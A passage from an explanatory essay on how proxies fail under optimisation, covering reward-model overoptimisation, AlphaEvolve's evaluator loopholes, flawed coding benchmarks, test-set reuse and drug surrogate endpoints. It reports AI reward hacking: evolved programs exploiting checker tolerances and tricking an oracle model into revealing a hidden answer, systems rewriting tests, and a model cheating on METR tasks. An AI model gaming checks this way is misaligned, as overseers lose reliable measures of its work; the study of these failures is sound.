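Theorems that only people have checked are less dependable. For example, Skalse and colleagues' result on unhackable proxies needed a later correction that excluded some very simple cases. A proof can also rest on an incorrect description of the world outside it. CompCert's PowerPC bugs lay in a formal description that the proof used as a premise, so checking every step of the reasoning would not have revealed them.

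Developers can extend a proof to cover parts of the system that were previously assumed to be correct, as they did with CompCert's front end and seL4's compiler. This takes a lot of work and cannot remove every assumption, because the proof eventually relies on a description of a physical device, and no proof can establish that the description includes everything the device does.

How much the remaining gap matters depends on whether anyone is looking for it. Noise on a radio link is random, so extra power and a way to request repeats will handle most surprises, but spies look for weaknesses. In 1964 Americans discovered more than 40 microphones in their embassy in Moscow. The NSA worried about the cipher machines, while most people worried about the conversations the Soviets had overheard. An ordinary microphone in the same room could record the machines' sounds well enough for an analyst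 to exploit them without breaking the cipher.

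## Experiments and records from machine learning

Nobody has written a specification for a helpful answer, so engineers can't prove that a language model will give one. They usually collect human ratings, train a second model to predict them, and use the predictions as the proxy. Only experiments can show how well this proxy holds up under optimisation. Machine-learning researchers can repeat the same optimisation at many strengths and measure each time how well the result meets the goal.

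### Learned judges under growing pressure

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how well a learned judge holds up under optimisation. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used the score of one large judge, with 6 billion parameters, as the goal instead. The large judge compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller judges, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. The smaller judges' scores were the proxy. A language model then wrote n answers to each request, a small judge picked one, and the large judge scored the pick.

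The small judge's own scores kept rising with n. The large judge's scores rose, peaked and then fell, following the formula

G = d(α − βd).

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the small judge. Best-of-n selection has a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 candidates and 10.0 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it on 60,000 and found that it predicted the results accurately.

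By this formula, the goal peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Because the divergence is d², the whole gain is lost only at four times the peak's divergence. If a judge were most useful for picking the best of 19 answers, where the divergence is about 2, its picks would still beat a random answer until roughly the best of 8,000. A smaller overshoot, such as picking the best of 57, would lose only about 6% of the maximum gain.

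Larger judges and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size did little better than chance. The researchers had expected a larger language model to exploit the judge sooner, but the goal peaked at almost the same divergence. The later decline also rules out the most benign explanation, independent bell-curve errors, because with those the goal would have kept rising.

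The large judge is itself a model, so these curves don't show what people would have preferred. OpenAI has reported similar limits from its work with human preferences. On tasks such as summarising, reinforcement learning typically reached a divergence of around 10 before the true objective began to fall. Picking the best of 60,000 samples produces about the same divergence. So a learned judge can be a useful proxy over a fairly wide range, if somebody keeps measuring the true objective and stops optimising before it falls.

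Some newer methods train the language model directly on preferences, with no separate judge to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same kind of decline in these methods, and the formula Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning describes it well. Judges often favour long answers, but correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

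### An exact checker on the same task

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, compared a learned judge with an exact checker in a random search for a hidden program. The hidden program had four steps, each using one of six operations, such as adding 1, multiplying by 3 or squaring. The exact checker ran each candidate program on eight inputs and counted how many outputs matched those of the hidden program. The learned judge, which was deliberately simple, predicted this score from the candidate's length and the operations in it, without running it. It had learned to do this from 1,000 scored examples.

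A random candidate matched 7.9% of the outputs on average. The exact checker's choice from 2,048 candidates matched 83.1%. The match rate for the learned judge's choices peaked at about 512 candidates and fell to 10.4% at 2,048, although the scores the judge gave them kept rising.

The exact checker succeeds by design in this experiment. The goal is the share of outputs that match, and the checker computes that share, so no program can score well on the proxy and badly on the goal. If the goal were to recover the hidden program, the checker would be a proxy too, and it could fail. For example, squaring and doubling give the same results for the inputs 0 and 2, so a checker that used only those two inputs could not tell them apart. The experiment does show that random search can find good programs when the checker is right, and that a shallow judge fails to select most of them.

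Reddy and Karmakar repeated the comparison with about 10 billion possible programs, and the decline did not reappear. The true score of the simple judge's choices levelled off at about 0.19. With a stronger learned judge, trained on 359 features of each program, the score rose from 0.056 to 0.357 at 4,096 candidates and was still improving. That was 59% of the exact checker's score, compared with 32% for the simple judge. A learned judge's choices therefore don't have to get worse at these pressures, but each additional candidate improves them less.

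They found something similar with commercial language models. One model wrote 32 or more solutions to each programming problem, then that model and a stronger one each judged the code without running it. The weaker judge's picks achieved 84% of the best available test score when it chose between two solutions, but only 73% when it chose among 32. The stronger judge's score fell from 86% to 82%, a change small enough to be chance. These problems were easy for the model that solved them, so the result may not carry over to tasks at the edge of a judge's ability.

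The judges made errors even on solutions that weren't written to deceive them. Reddy and Karmakar searched each set of 32 ordinary solutions for the one that the weaker judge overrated most, and the average error on these solutions was 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a worst case, because finding such a solution requires knowing the true scores, and ordinary selection will often pick a different one. They also asked a model to write subtly wrong code that would fool the judge, but most of the code was correct.

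The most effective fix was to keep measuring the true goal and retraining the judge on the results. In one version of the small experiment, the researchers ran the 32 programs that the simple judge rated highest, retrained it on the results, and repeated this for ten rounds. The true score of its top choice rose from 0.154 to 0.306, whereas with an unchanged judge it fell to 0.125. Retraining also helped under reinforcement learning, where the true reward fell by 90% with an unchanged judge. Retraining the same judge on a 10% stream of executed results kept the true reward six times as high as it was with the unchanged judge.

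### Loopholes in numerical scores

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches much more inventively than random sampling does. A language model rewrites computer programs, an evaluator supplied by the user scores them, and the better programs become the starting point for the next round. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest.

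In one problem, the goal is to place as many points as possible on a 64 × 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had reached 110 points and suspected that 112 was possible, but could not find such an arrangement in many months of trying. AlphaEvolve found one in a few days, after its users suggested that the best arrangement was probably close to symmetrical. Squared distances on a grid are whole numbers, so a checker can compare them without rounding for all 227,920 sets of three points. An arrangement that contains an isosceles triangle cannot pass this check, however long the search runs.

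Most of the problems involve measurements that a computer has to round. Terence Tao, one of the paper's four authors, writes in *math discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in their checking code. One task was to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The first checker allowed a small error in the distances. Placing several corners almost on top of one another can satisfy such a checker, because they are then nearly the same distance from any corner far away.

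A similar problem arises when a condition must hold everywhere but the checker tests it only at certain points. A function that must never be negative can dip below zero between two test points. This is another case of the extremal mechanism. The approximation was good enough for any function a mathematician was likely to try, but optimisation pushed the search towards functions for which it failed.

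The researchers repaired such scores by making sure that any remaining error could only lower them. In one problem, the aim is to find the largest solid that can pass through a corridor with two turns in different planes. AlphaEvolve proposed a path, and a program cut away every part of a block that would leave the corridor as the block followed that path. Standard geometry software accumulated rounding errors over thousands of cuts, so the researchers divided the block into small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor. This gave a volume of at least 1.81, compared with an ordinary estimate of 1.84. The lower figure still exceeds their estimates for the two earlier candidates, 1.74 and 1.77.

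*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a way to guard against rounding errors without changing the search. The work of multiplying two n × n tables of numbers grows as some power of n, and mathematicians want to find the lowest possible power. AlphaEvolve improved a program that uses ordinary rounded arithmetic to search for upper limits on that power. Afterwards, the researchers converted the best solution to fractions, recomputed everything exactly, and rounded every logarithm in the direction that kept the claim valid.

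Separating the search from the final check also means that the score used in the search doesn't have to match the goal. Georgiev and colleagues looked for arrangements of cylinders that all touch one another. A smooth score based on the distances between cylinders worked faster and better than counting how many touched, since it gives near misses some credit, which helps guide the search. At worst, an imperfect proxy wastes search time here, because any arrangement that misses the goal will fail the exact check at the end.

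### Scores that test the wrong thing

Exact arithmetic doesn't help if the checker tests the wrong condition. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a search for a quantity that measures progress in a step-by-step geometric procedure. In the first few runs, some candidates relied on the number of certain objects the procedure had created. Because that number increases as the procedure runs, it indicates progress whatever happens to the geometry. The researchers then stopped candidates from using any such record of the past.

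Georgiev and colleagues report a less clear case. A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that cover a 2025 × 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and column stays uncovered. The researchers asked AlphaEvolve for a method that works for every grid size, but scored it only on sizes that are perfect squares. It found methods that were optimal for every perfect square, but when they tested one of these on other sizes, the results were inconsistent. Since 2025 is 45², this method gives an optimal tiling for the Olympiad's grid. It fails only if the goal is a method for every grid size, as the researchers' instructions specified.

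In another experiment, the evolved programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function and could pay to query an "oracle", a cheap language model instructed not to reveal the function. After a while, the best-scoring programs were the ones that tricked the oracle into repeating the function in its reply. The researchers then limited the oracle to answering yes or no, which stopped it from revealing the function, although many of its answers were wrong.

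The opposite mistake also occurred, with a correct strategy scoring too low. In a logic puzzle, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that should have won $110 every time, but it earned only $83 on average because the cheap language models that played the guards misunderstood the questions. Later rounds improved the score by rewording the questions. This was useful if the goal was a strategy that worked with those particular guards, but irrelevant if the goal was a logically correct one.

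*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) says that part of the mathematician's job is to design scores that reflect the intended mathematics. In these cases people found the loopholes by looking at what the winning programs did, which is feasible when the output is a polygon or a page of code and an expert is there to check it.

### Formal proof

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows by rule. It can verify a claim about infinitely many cases, which no list of tests can do. Georgiev and colleagues used one for a problem about the smallest sets that contain a line in every direction, in a three-dimensional space with finitely many points. They scored an AI system, AlphaEvolve, on the average size of its sets for many large prime numbers. A second system, Deep Think, then worked out a general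 formula and a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. The corresponding proof in four dimensions was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

AlphaProof also used Lean as a training target. According to Reddy and Karmakar, it trained on millions of problems that software had translated into formal language, and only proofs that Lean accepted counted. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a system for geometry problems, together reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 Olympiad. The Olympiad was a better test than the number of proofs Lean accepted in training, because people outside the project chose the problems.

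Mistranslated problems probably do little harm in training. A garbled problem is still a mathematical statement, so rewarding a valid proof of it still rewards valid reasoning. Mistranslation matters much more to someone who wants an answer to a particular question. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove something about all even numbers, but her formal version accidentally assumes that the number is both even and odd. No such number exists, so any claim about one is true by default. Lean will accept a two-line proof from which she learns nothing about even numbers.

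Lean's rules can also differ from what a reader expects. For instance, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A translator who forgets this may turn a true statement into a false one, or a hard one into an easy one. If a search can change the statement as well as the proof, optimisation will favour statements that are easy by accident. The proof checker is a near-perfect proxy for validity, but someone outside the search has to control which statement it checks.

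OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 mathematical manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, is a large example. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI warned of possible errors in results without formal proofs. Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs. For those, a reader can skip the argument and check whether the formal statement matches the theorem, which is usually much less work. It is too early to say how many of the results will hold up.

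### Coding tests that failed

Programmers usually rely on tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that such checks are narrow proxies, even though they apply fixed rules. A checker that looks only at the final answer to a mathematics problem gives full marks for a lucky guess with invented reasoning. A system that can edit files may rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program.

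SWE-bench Verified was a popular measure of how well AI systems write software. It consists of 500 real problems from software projects, with automatic tests to check proposed solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or one in six of the benchmark. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

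These two flaws reinforce each other, because a correct but unexpected solution can fail a faulty test that a model will pass if it has memorised the project's own solution. The faulty problems make little difference when comparing weak models, which fail them anyway, but they may decide the ranking of the strongest models. The benchmark could therefore have been a good guide for years and then stopped being one, even though its tests had not changed.

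It is also difficult to decide what to do with an exploit after finding it. METR, an organisation that estimates the length of tasks AI systems can complete, reported in June 2026 that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. Counting these attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting them as failures may understate its ability, since it might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. METR did not consider its figures robust.

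### Test sets that survived years of reuse

Researchers often choose methods by their scores on the same few tests, so one would expect those scores to become less reliable as the tests are reused, even if nobody cheats. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 10,000 sets of answers chosen by coin toss. The best set will get about 56% right, but it would get only about 50% right on new questions. Researchers who try thousands of methods on one test set and keep whatever scores best face a milder form of the same risk.

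Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked whether this had happened to two heavily used collections of labelled pictures, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and tested existing models on them. Accuracy was 3–15% lower on the new CIFAR-10 pictures and 11–14% lower on the new ImageNet pictures. But the models ranked in almost exactly the same order, and each percentage point gained on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new test.

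The growth in later models' lead on new pictures is the important finding, because the lead would have shrunk if it had come from adapting to accidents of the old test. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes the overall drop in accuracy largely to differences between the old and new pictures. The old test sets were therefore a very good guide to which model was better, even though they did not reliably predict how accurate a model would be on new pictures.

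Two collections of pictures are a small sample, but *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, covers 120 contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model. Kaggle splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their public scores throughout the contest, but their private scores, which decide the winner, stay hidden until the end. The public score is the proxy, and the private score is an independent check that nobody could optimise for directly.

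In the 34 contests that measured simple accuracy, public and private scores rose together in all but one, where the organisers confirmed that the split had not been properly random. One contest received more than 35,000 submissions and showed almost no gap between public and private scores. Among the top 10% of submissions, gaps were typically about one percentage point or less. They were larger in two other contests, one with a public test of only 90 examples and the other with data from only seven people. The gaps were often too large to be explained by chance alone, so some adaptation to the public test probably did occur, but it had little effect on accuracy.

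Deliberate adaptation can still change a ranking. In a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson in physics data, with nearly 2,000 participants, one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team led the public ranking but finished eighth. Kaggle's rules discourage this by awarding nothing for a high public score. The contests therefore show how well a test holds up when the people optimising it have a reason not to exploit it.

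Later evidence mostly agrees. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of contests, finds that public and private scores generally move in parallel, with considerable variation. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines automatic searches for a model's best settings and finds that about 60% ended with settings at least as good as any they had found earlier, while the rest ended with worse ones. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes its authors as "deeply surprised" that reuse had not been a problem in practice.

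### Why the rankings held

Part of the explanation, developed in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that competing models resemble one another. Suppose two models each classify 90% of 10,000 pictures correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, exactly one of them will be right on about 18% of the pictures, and chance alone will typically separate their scores by 0.42 percentage points. If they mostly make the same mistakes, so that exactly one is right on only 4% of the pictures, the typical gap falls to 0.2 points. An unlucky selection of pictures then lowers both scores about equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. The paper also mentions that a test with many possible labels is harder to overfit.

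Researchers also get very little information from a test set. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, studied this with AI agents that design and train models. An agent could submit up to 50 models, and after each one it learned only whether the model had beaten the best so far. Suppose the agent finds seven improvements. The first submission always counts as one, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 submissions in about 14 million ways. The test results can therefore lead the agent to at most 14 million different final models.

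That sounds like a lot, but the possible error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of this number. If the agent could have ended up with any of N models, and the test has n examples, then with probability 1 − δ all N scores are within

√[ln(2N/δ) / (2n)]

of the models' true accuracy. With 5,000 examples and the paper's choice of δ, this is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. Multiplying the number of possible models by 14 million only doubles the margin of error. The guarantee doesn't depend on how clever the agent is, because it counts only what the agent can learn from the test.

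Ordinary researchers see full scores, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them directly. Bertran and colleagues therefore let agents see full scores and tested how much of the resulting method was specific to the test. They compressed the method into a description too short to hold the peculiarities of thousands of test examples, then gave it to a fresh agent that had the training data but no access to the test. Across eight tasks, descriptions of 32 tokens (word fragments) were largely enough to match the original performance. In one language task, 16 tokens were enough but 8 were too few.

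The same agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the test data and told them to raise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, they scored more than 10% better on the test data than on fresh data. These gains disappeared when a fresh agent worked from a short description. Test sets thus seem to have stayed reliable because researchers were looking for methods that can be described briefly, and received too little information to do anything else. However, the evidence is weaker because the fresh agent could fill in details from a modern language model's knowledge, which may include published work on the same well-known data.

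### Contamination

Language models learn from text, much of it from the internet, where many tests are also posted. A model may therefore have seen a test's questions together with the answers, which is called contamination. Contamination removes the protection that kept the older test sets useful. Fifty yes-or-no replies convey at most 50 bits of information about a test, whereas the correct labels for 10,000 pictures in ten equally common categories contain about 33,000 bits, enough for a model to get every picture right without learning anything about pictures in general.

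Test solutions can enter a model's training data without anyone intending it. Someone posts a solution, a program collects the page, and a later model reproduces the solution when it meets the problem. Similarity between models no longer protects the ranking either, because two models may have seen different parts of the test. Kaggle competitors had little opportunity to learn the test answers, because the labels were hidden, and little motive to inflate the public score, because the prize depended on the private one. Developers of language models, by contrast, often advertise the public score itself.

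Contamination is also harder to check for than ordinary overfitting. Bertran and colleagues could give a short description to an agent that had never seen the test. Doing the equivalent for a language model would mean retraining it from scratch without the test in its data, which is extremely expensive and requires finding every copy and paraphrase of the questions. It is usually cheaper to make a new test by the old procedure, as Recht and colleagues did. But once the new questions are published, they can also end up in training data, so the new test has to stay private or be replaced regularly.

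## Clinical trials of surrogate endpoints

A new test set is still a proxy for the work people want a model to do, but medical researchers can sometimes measure the goal itself, for example by counting deaths. This may take years and thousands of patients, so many drug trials use a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measurement such as blood cholesterol or tumour size that stands in for the outcome patients care about.

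A randomised trial gives unusually clear evidence on whether a surrogate endpoint works. Researchers randomly assign patients to a drug or a placebo, so the two groups differ at the start only by chance. If the trial is large and long enough, it measures the drug's effect on both the surrogate and survival.

Drug development also optimises strongly for the surrogate. A company may screen thousands of compounds, keep those that move the surrogate furthest, and choose the dose on the same basis. But each compound changes the surrogate in a new way and may also affect the body by other routes, which is the causal mechanism that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. A correlation among untreated patients gives no information about those other routes.

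### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict standard. A measurement counts as a surrogate only if testing whether treatments differ in their effect on it is also a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true endpoint. His main condition for this is

h(t | M, x) = h(t | M),

where h is the death rate at time t, M is the patient's history of surrogate readings up to then, and x is the treatment. Once you know the readings, knowing which drug the patient took should tell you nothing more about the risk of death. The readings must also predict death, and the treatment's effects on them must not happen to cancel out in the average risk.

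Suppose 2,000 heart patients join a trial, and half of them take a drug against irregular heartbeats.

| Group | Irregular heartbeats | Patients | Risk of death | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | Frequent | 500 | 10% | 50 |
| Placebo | Rare | 500 | 4% | 20 |
| Drug | Frequent | 100 | 14% | 14 |
| Drug | Rare | 900 | 8% | 72 |

Patients with frequent irregular heartbeats die more often in both groups, and the drug reduces the number of such patients from 500 to 100. Yet 86 patients die on the drug and only 70 on the placebo. If Prentice's condition held, the drug group would have the same risks as the placebo group, 10% with frequent irregular heartbeats and 4% without, and 46 would die. The drug adds 4 percentage points to every patient's risk through an effect that isn't reflected in the surrogate. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and *Incorporating Covariates into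 Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* warns that the usual tests of a surrogate cannot fully rule it out.

Prentice's condition is hard to confirm. A trial that finds no leftover effect of treatment may have been too small to detect one. Comparing patients with the same readings also loses some of the benefit of randomisation, since people whose heartbeat settles on a drug may differ from those whose heartbeat settles without it. The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice".

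Statisticians therefore also look across trials, to see whether treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate have a larger effect on the outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* observes that candidate surrogates usually predict the outcome when researchers compare patients, but less often when they compare treatments. Prentice had expected something like this. He thought blood pressure might work as a surrogate when comparing blood pressure drugs, but probably not cholesterol drugs.

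### Drugs that calmed the heartbeat

Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with a higher risk of sudden death, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether three of these drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, also saved lives. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered a first phase in which they tried the drugs. The investigators then randomised only the 1,727 whose extra heartbeats a drug had suppressed, so a drug had already improved the surrogate in everyone in both the drug and placebo groups.

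NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* records that 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989. They stopped moricizine in 1991, also because of excess deaths, according to Veeva's trial record *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*.

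Arrhythmia killed 43 patients on the two drugs and 16 on placebo, so fatal arrhythmias became more common even though the drugs suppressed ordinary extra heartbeats. Other heart problems killed 17 patients on the drugs and 5 on placebo, and the investigators could not explain why. Fainting, new heart attacks and several other nonfatal problems were equally common in both groups, so a trial that counted those instead of deaths would also have missed the danger.

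### A drug that improved cholesterol

Torcetrapib blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles ("good cholesterol") and into others, including LDL ("bad cholesterol"). In the ILLUMINATE trial, 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk took either torcetrapib with atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, or atorvastatin alone. After a year on torcetrapib, patients' HDL cholesterol had risen by 72% and their LDL cholesterol had fallen by 25%. But their rate of major cardiovascular events was 25% higher than the other group's, and their death rate was 58% higher. The investigators ended the trial early.

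Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 points on average, but this does not seem to explain the deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that 1.5% of patients with little or no rise in blood pressure died, compared with 0.9% of those with a larger rise. Deaths were also more common among patients whose potassium fell or whose bicarbonate rose. This suggests that aldosterone played a role, since torcetrapib increased this hormone and it affects both. These comparisons are only clues, because patients were not randomly assigned to have particular side effects.

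### Viral load in HIV

Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, is probably the strongest surrogate in this group. In a 1997 trial, 1,156 patients took either two antiviral drugs or two plus a third, indinavir, which reduced viral load much further. In the first group, 11% developed AIDS or died, compared with 6% in the second. A later trial assigned 5,472 patients to either continuous treatment or treatment that paused whenever their count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, was high enough. Viral load rebounded during the pauses, and 55 patients in that group died, compared with 30 on continuous treatment.

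The CD4 count, another common surrogate in HIV medicine, held up less well. Interleukin-2, an immune-system protein, raises the count without suppressing the virus. In two trials, a total of 5,806 patients took antiviral drugs with or without interleukin-2 and were followed for seven to eight years. Those given interleukin-2 had higher CD4 counts but were no less likely to fall seriously ill or die.

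The evidence for viral load covers antiviral drugs that keep the virus suppressed for a long time. The small, short-lived reductions from the weak early drugs predicted clinical outcomes less reliably. Viral load is also little help in judging which of two modern combinations is better, because both usually suppress the virus and the remaining differences are in side effects on the heart, kidneys or weight.

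### Clearing hepatitis C

The usual surrogate endpoint in hepatitis C trials is a sustained virological response, meaning that tests still find no virus 12 or 24 weeks after treatment ends. This is close to a cure, since the virus remains undetectable for years in about 99% of these patients. Among 530 patients with advanced liver scarring who had taken interferon, an older treatment, 9% of those with a sustained response died within ten years, compared with 26% of the others. But the comparison was not randomised, and people who respond to interferon may have been healthier to begin with.

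Reducing the virus without clearing it is a much worse surrogate. In a trial of 1,050 patients whose earlier treatment had failed, half took low-dose interferon for three and a half years. Their viral load fell and their liver inflammation improved, but 34% of each group died or had serious liver problems. As *Innovations in Pediatric Therapeutics Development* points out, researchers often don't know how large or lasting a change in a marker has to be before patients benefit.

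Newer antiviral tablets clear the hepatitis C virus in more than 90% of patients. Their trials were too short to show an effect on survival, and a 2017 Cochrane review could neither confirm nor reject one. A later French study of about 10,000 patients found that treated patients died at roughly half the rate of untreated ones, after adjustment for other differences. A long placebo trial now seems unjustifiable because it would withhold a cure. The case for this surrogate therefore rests partly on biology and observational data, which seem convincing, although clearing the virus doesn't undo existing liver scarring or remove the risk of liver cancer.

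### LDL cholesterol across drug classes

LDL cholesterol is the most widely tested surrogate endpoint. In a 2010 analysis of 26 statin trials with about 170,000 participants, each 1 millimole per litre (about 39 milligrams per decilitre) reduction in LDL cut major vascular events by about 22%. Statins might have prevented some of these events in another way, so trials of drugs that lower LDL by different routes are more informative.

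| Drug | Main route | Patients | Events with drug | Events without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ezetimibe | Less absorption from the gut | 18,144 | 32.7% | 34.7% |
| Evolocumab | Faster removal from the blood | 27,564 | 9.8% | 11.3% |
| Bempedoic acid | Less production in the liver | 13,970 | 11.7% | 13.3% |
| Anacetrapib | Blocks CETP | 30,449 | 10.8% | 11.8% |

The trials counted different events over different periods, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. All four drugs reduced events, but none of these trials showed a clear reduction in deaths from all causes. LDL is therefore a well-supported surrogate for heart attacks and strokes but a less certain one for survival.

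The anacetrapib trial is most useful for interpreting torcetrapib's harm, since both drugs block CETP. *Effects of Anacetrapib in Patients with Atherosclerotic Vascular Disease* (Bowman, Hopewell and colleagues) notes that earlier drugs of this kind had neutral or harmful effects. Anacetrapib's modest benefit suggests that torcetrapib's harm came mostly from something other than blocking CETP. Anacetrapib also roughly doubled HDL, but its benefit was about as large as the fall in LDL and similar particles would predict, so the rise in HDL probably contributed little.

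LDL cholesterol failed as a proxy in a trial of evacetrapib, a third drug of this type. The drug lowered LDL cholesterol by about 31% in 12,092 patients but made no difference to cardiovascular events. The trial may have been too short. Another possible explanation is that the number of LDL particles does the damage, and drugs of this type remove more cholesterol than particles. LDL cholesterol would then be a proxy for the particle count, and an unreliable one for these drugs.

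### How often approved drugs later showed a benefit

Most surrogates have much less evidence behind them. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases if their effect on a surrogate is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) traced 166 accelerated approvals of cancer treatments from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, 102 had become regular approvals, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were still unresolved. Of the 102 confirmatory trials behind the regular approvals, 34 showed longer survival. Only 35 reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement.

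A trial without a survival gain doesn't prove that the drug is useless. The trial may have been too small, or patients in the comparison group may have switched to the new drug when their cancer grew. In November 2026 the FDA declined to approve the lung cancer drug ivonescimab after a trial with an inconclusive survival result. IBTimes UK's *FDA Rejects Promising Lung Cancer Drug Despite 48% Reduction in Risk* (2026) reports that the typical time before the cancer progressed rose from 4.4 to 6.8 months. Median survival was 16.8 months instead of 14, according to BioSpace's *Summit's ivonescimab optimism meets FDA scrutiny*, but the difference was not statistically significant. The FDA also doubted that the progression result applied to American patients, because 93% of the recorded progressions and deaths were among patients enrolled in China.

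Drugs can receive regular approval without anyone having checked whether they benefit patients. TRT World's *Most fast-track cancer drugs lack life benefits* describes a study of 46 cancer drugs given accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017. The FDA converted 63% of them to regular approval, although only 43% had shown a clinical benefit. Outside cancer, Craven (2025) reports in *Study* that 10 of 19 conversions again relied on surrogates. In 7 of the 19, the confirmatory trial used the same endpoint as the original one, which can show that the first result wasn't luck but not that the surrogate predicts clinical benefit.

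Regulators now rely more heavily on surrogates. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study of 385 cancer drug approvals. Between 2006–2010 and 2021–2025, the share that used survival as the main endpoint fell from 40% to 18.7%, while the share that used response rate, the proportion of patients whose tumours shrink by a predefined amount, rose from 10% to 42.6%. Most recent approvals based on surrogates were regular ones, without the confirmatory trial that accelerated approval requires.

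### What lets a surrogate transfer

A surrogate is safer when the disease does much more harm through it than the drug does through side effects. Arrhythmia killed about 2.2% of the placebo patients in the heartbeat trial. A drug that prevented all of those deaths would still not have reduced deaths overall if its side effects killed 2.2% of patients. Untreated HIV eventually kills most people who have it, so an antiviral drug can have serious side effects and still save many lives.

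The torcetrapib trial allows a rough estimate of how much harm the drug's other effects did. If patients started with an LDL level of about 80 milligrams per decilitre, a 25% fall should have prevented about 12% of major events, going by the statin trials. Events instead rose by 25%, so the other effects would have had to raise the risk by around 40%, or somewhat less if lowering LDL with torcetrapib helps less than lowering it with statins. The fall in LDL could therefore have been an accurate measure of one part of the drug's effect, even though it was a very poor predictor of the total.

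The best evidence that a surrogate will hold for a new drug is a similar benefit from existing drugs that change it by different routes, because unrelated drugs are unlikely to share the same helpful side effect. Interleukin-2 raised CD4 counts without the benefit seen with other drugs, but drugs that lower LDL by different routes have mostly brought similar benefits. A company with a new way of lowering LDL can therefore expect some benefit from the lower LDL itself. It still has to find out what else the drug does, and a rare fatal side effect may only appear after thousands of people have taken it.

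## Field studies of pay and service targets

Workers usually know how their employer measures them and can shift their effort towards whatever is measured, whereas a drug's side effects don't depend on which outcome a trial measures. Economists have a fairly simple theory of how this shift harms the work that isn't measured. Field studies can test the theory by examining that work after an employer or a government ties money or jobs to a measure.

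### Rewarding one task among several

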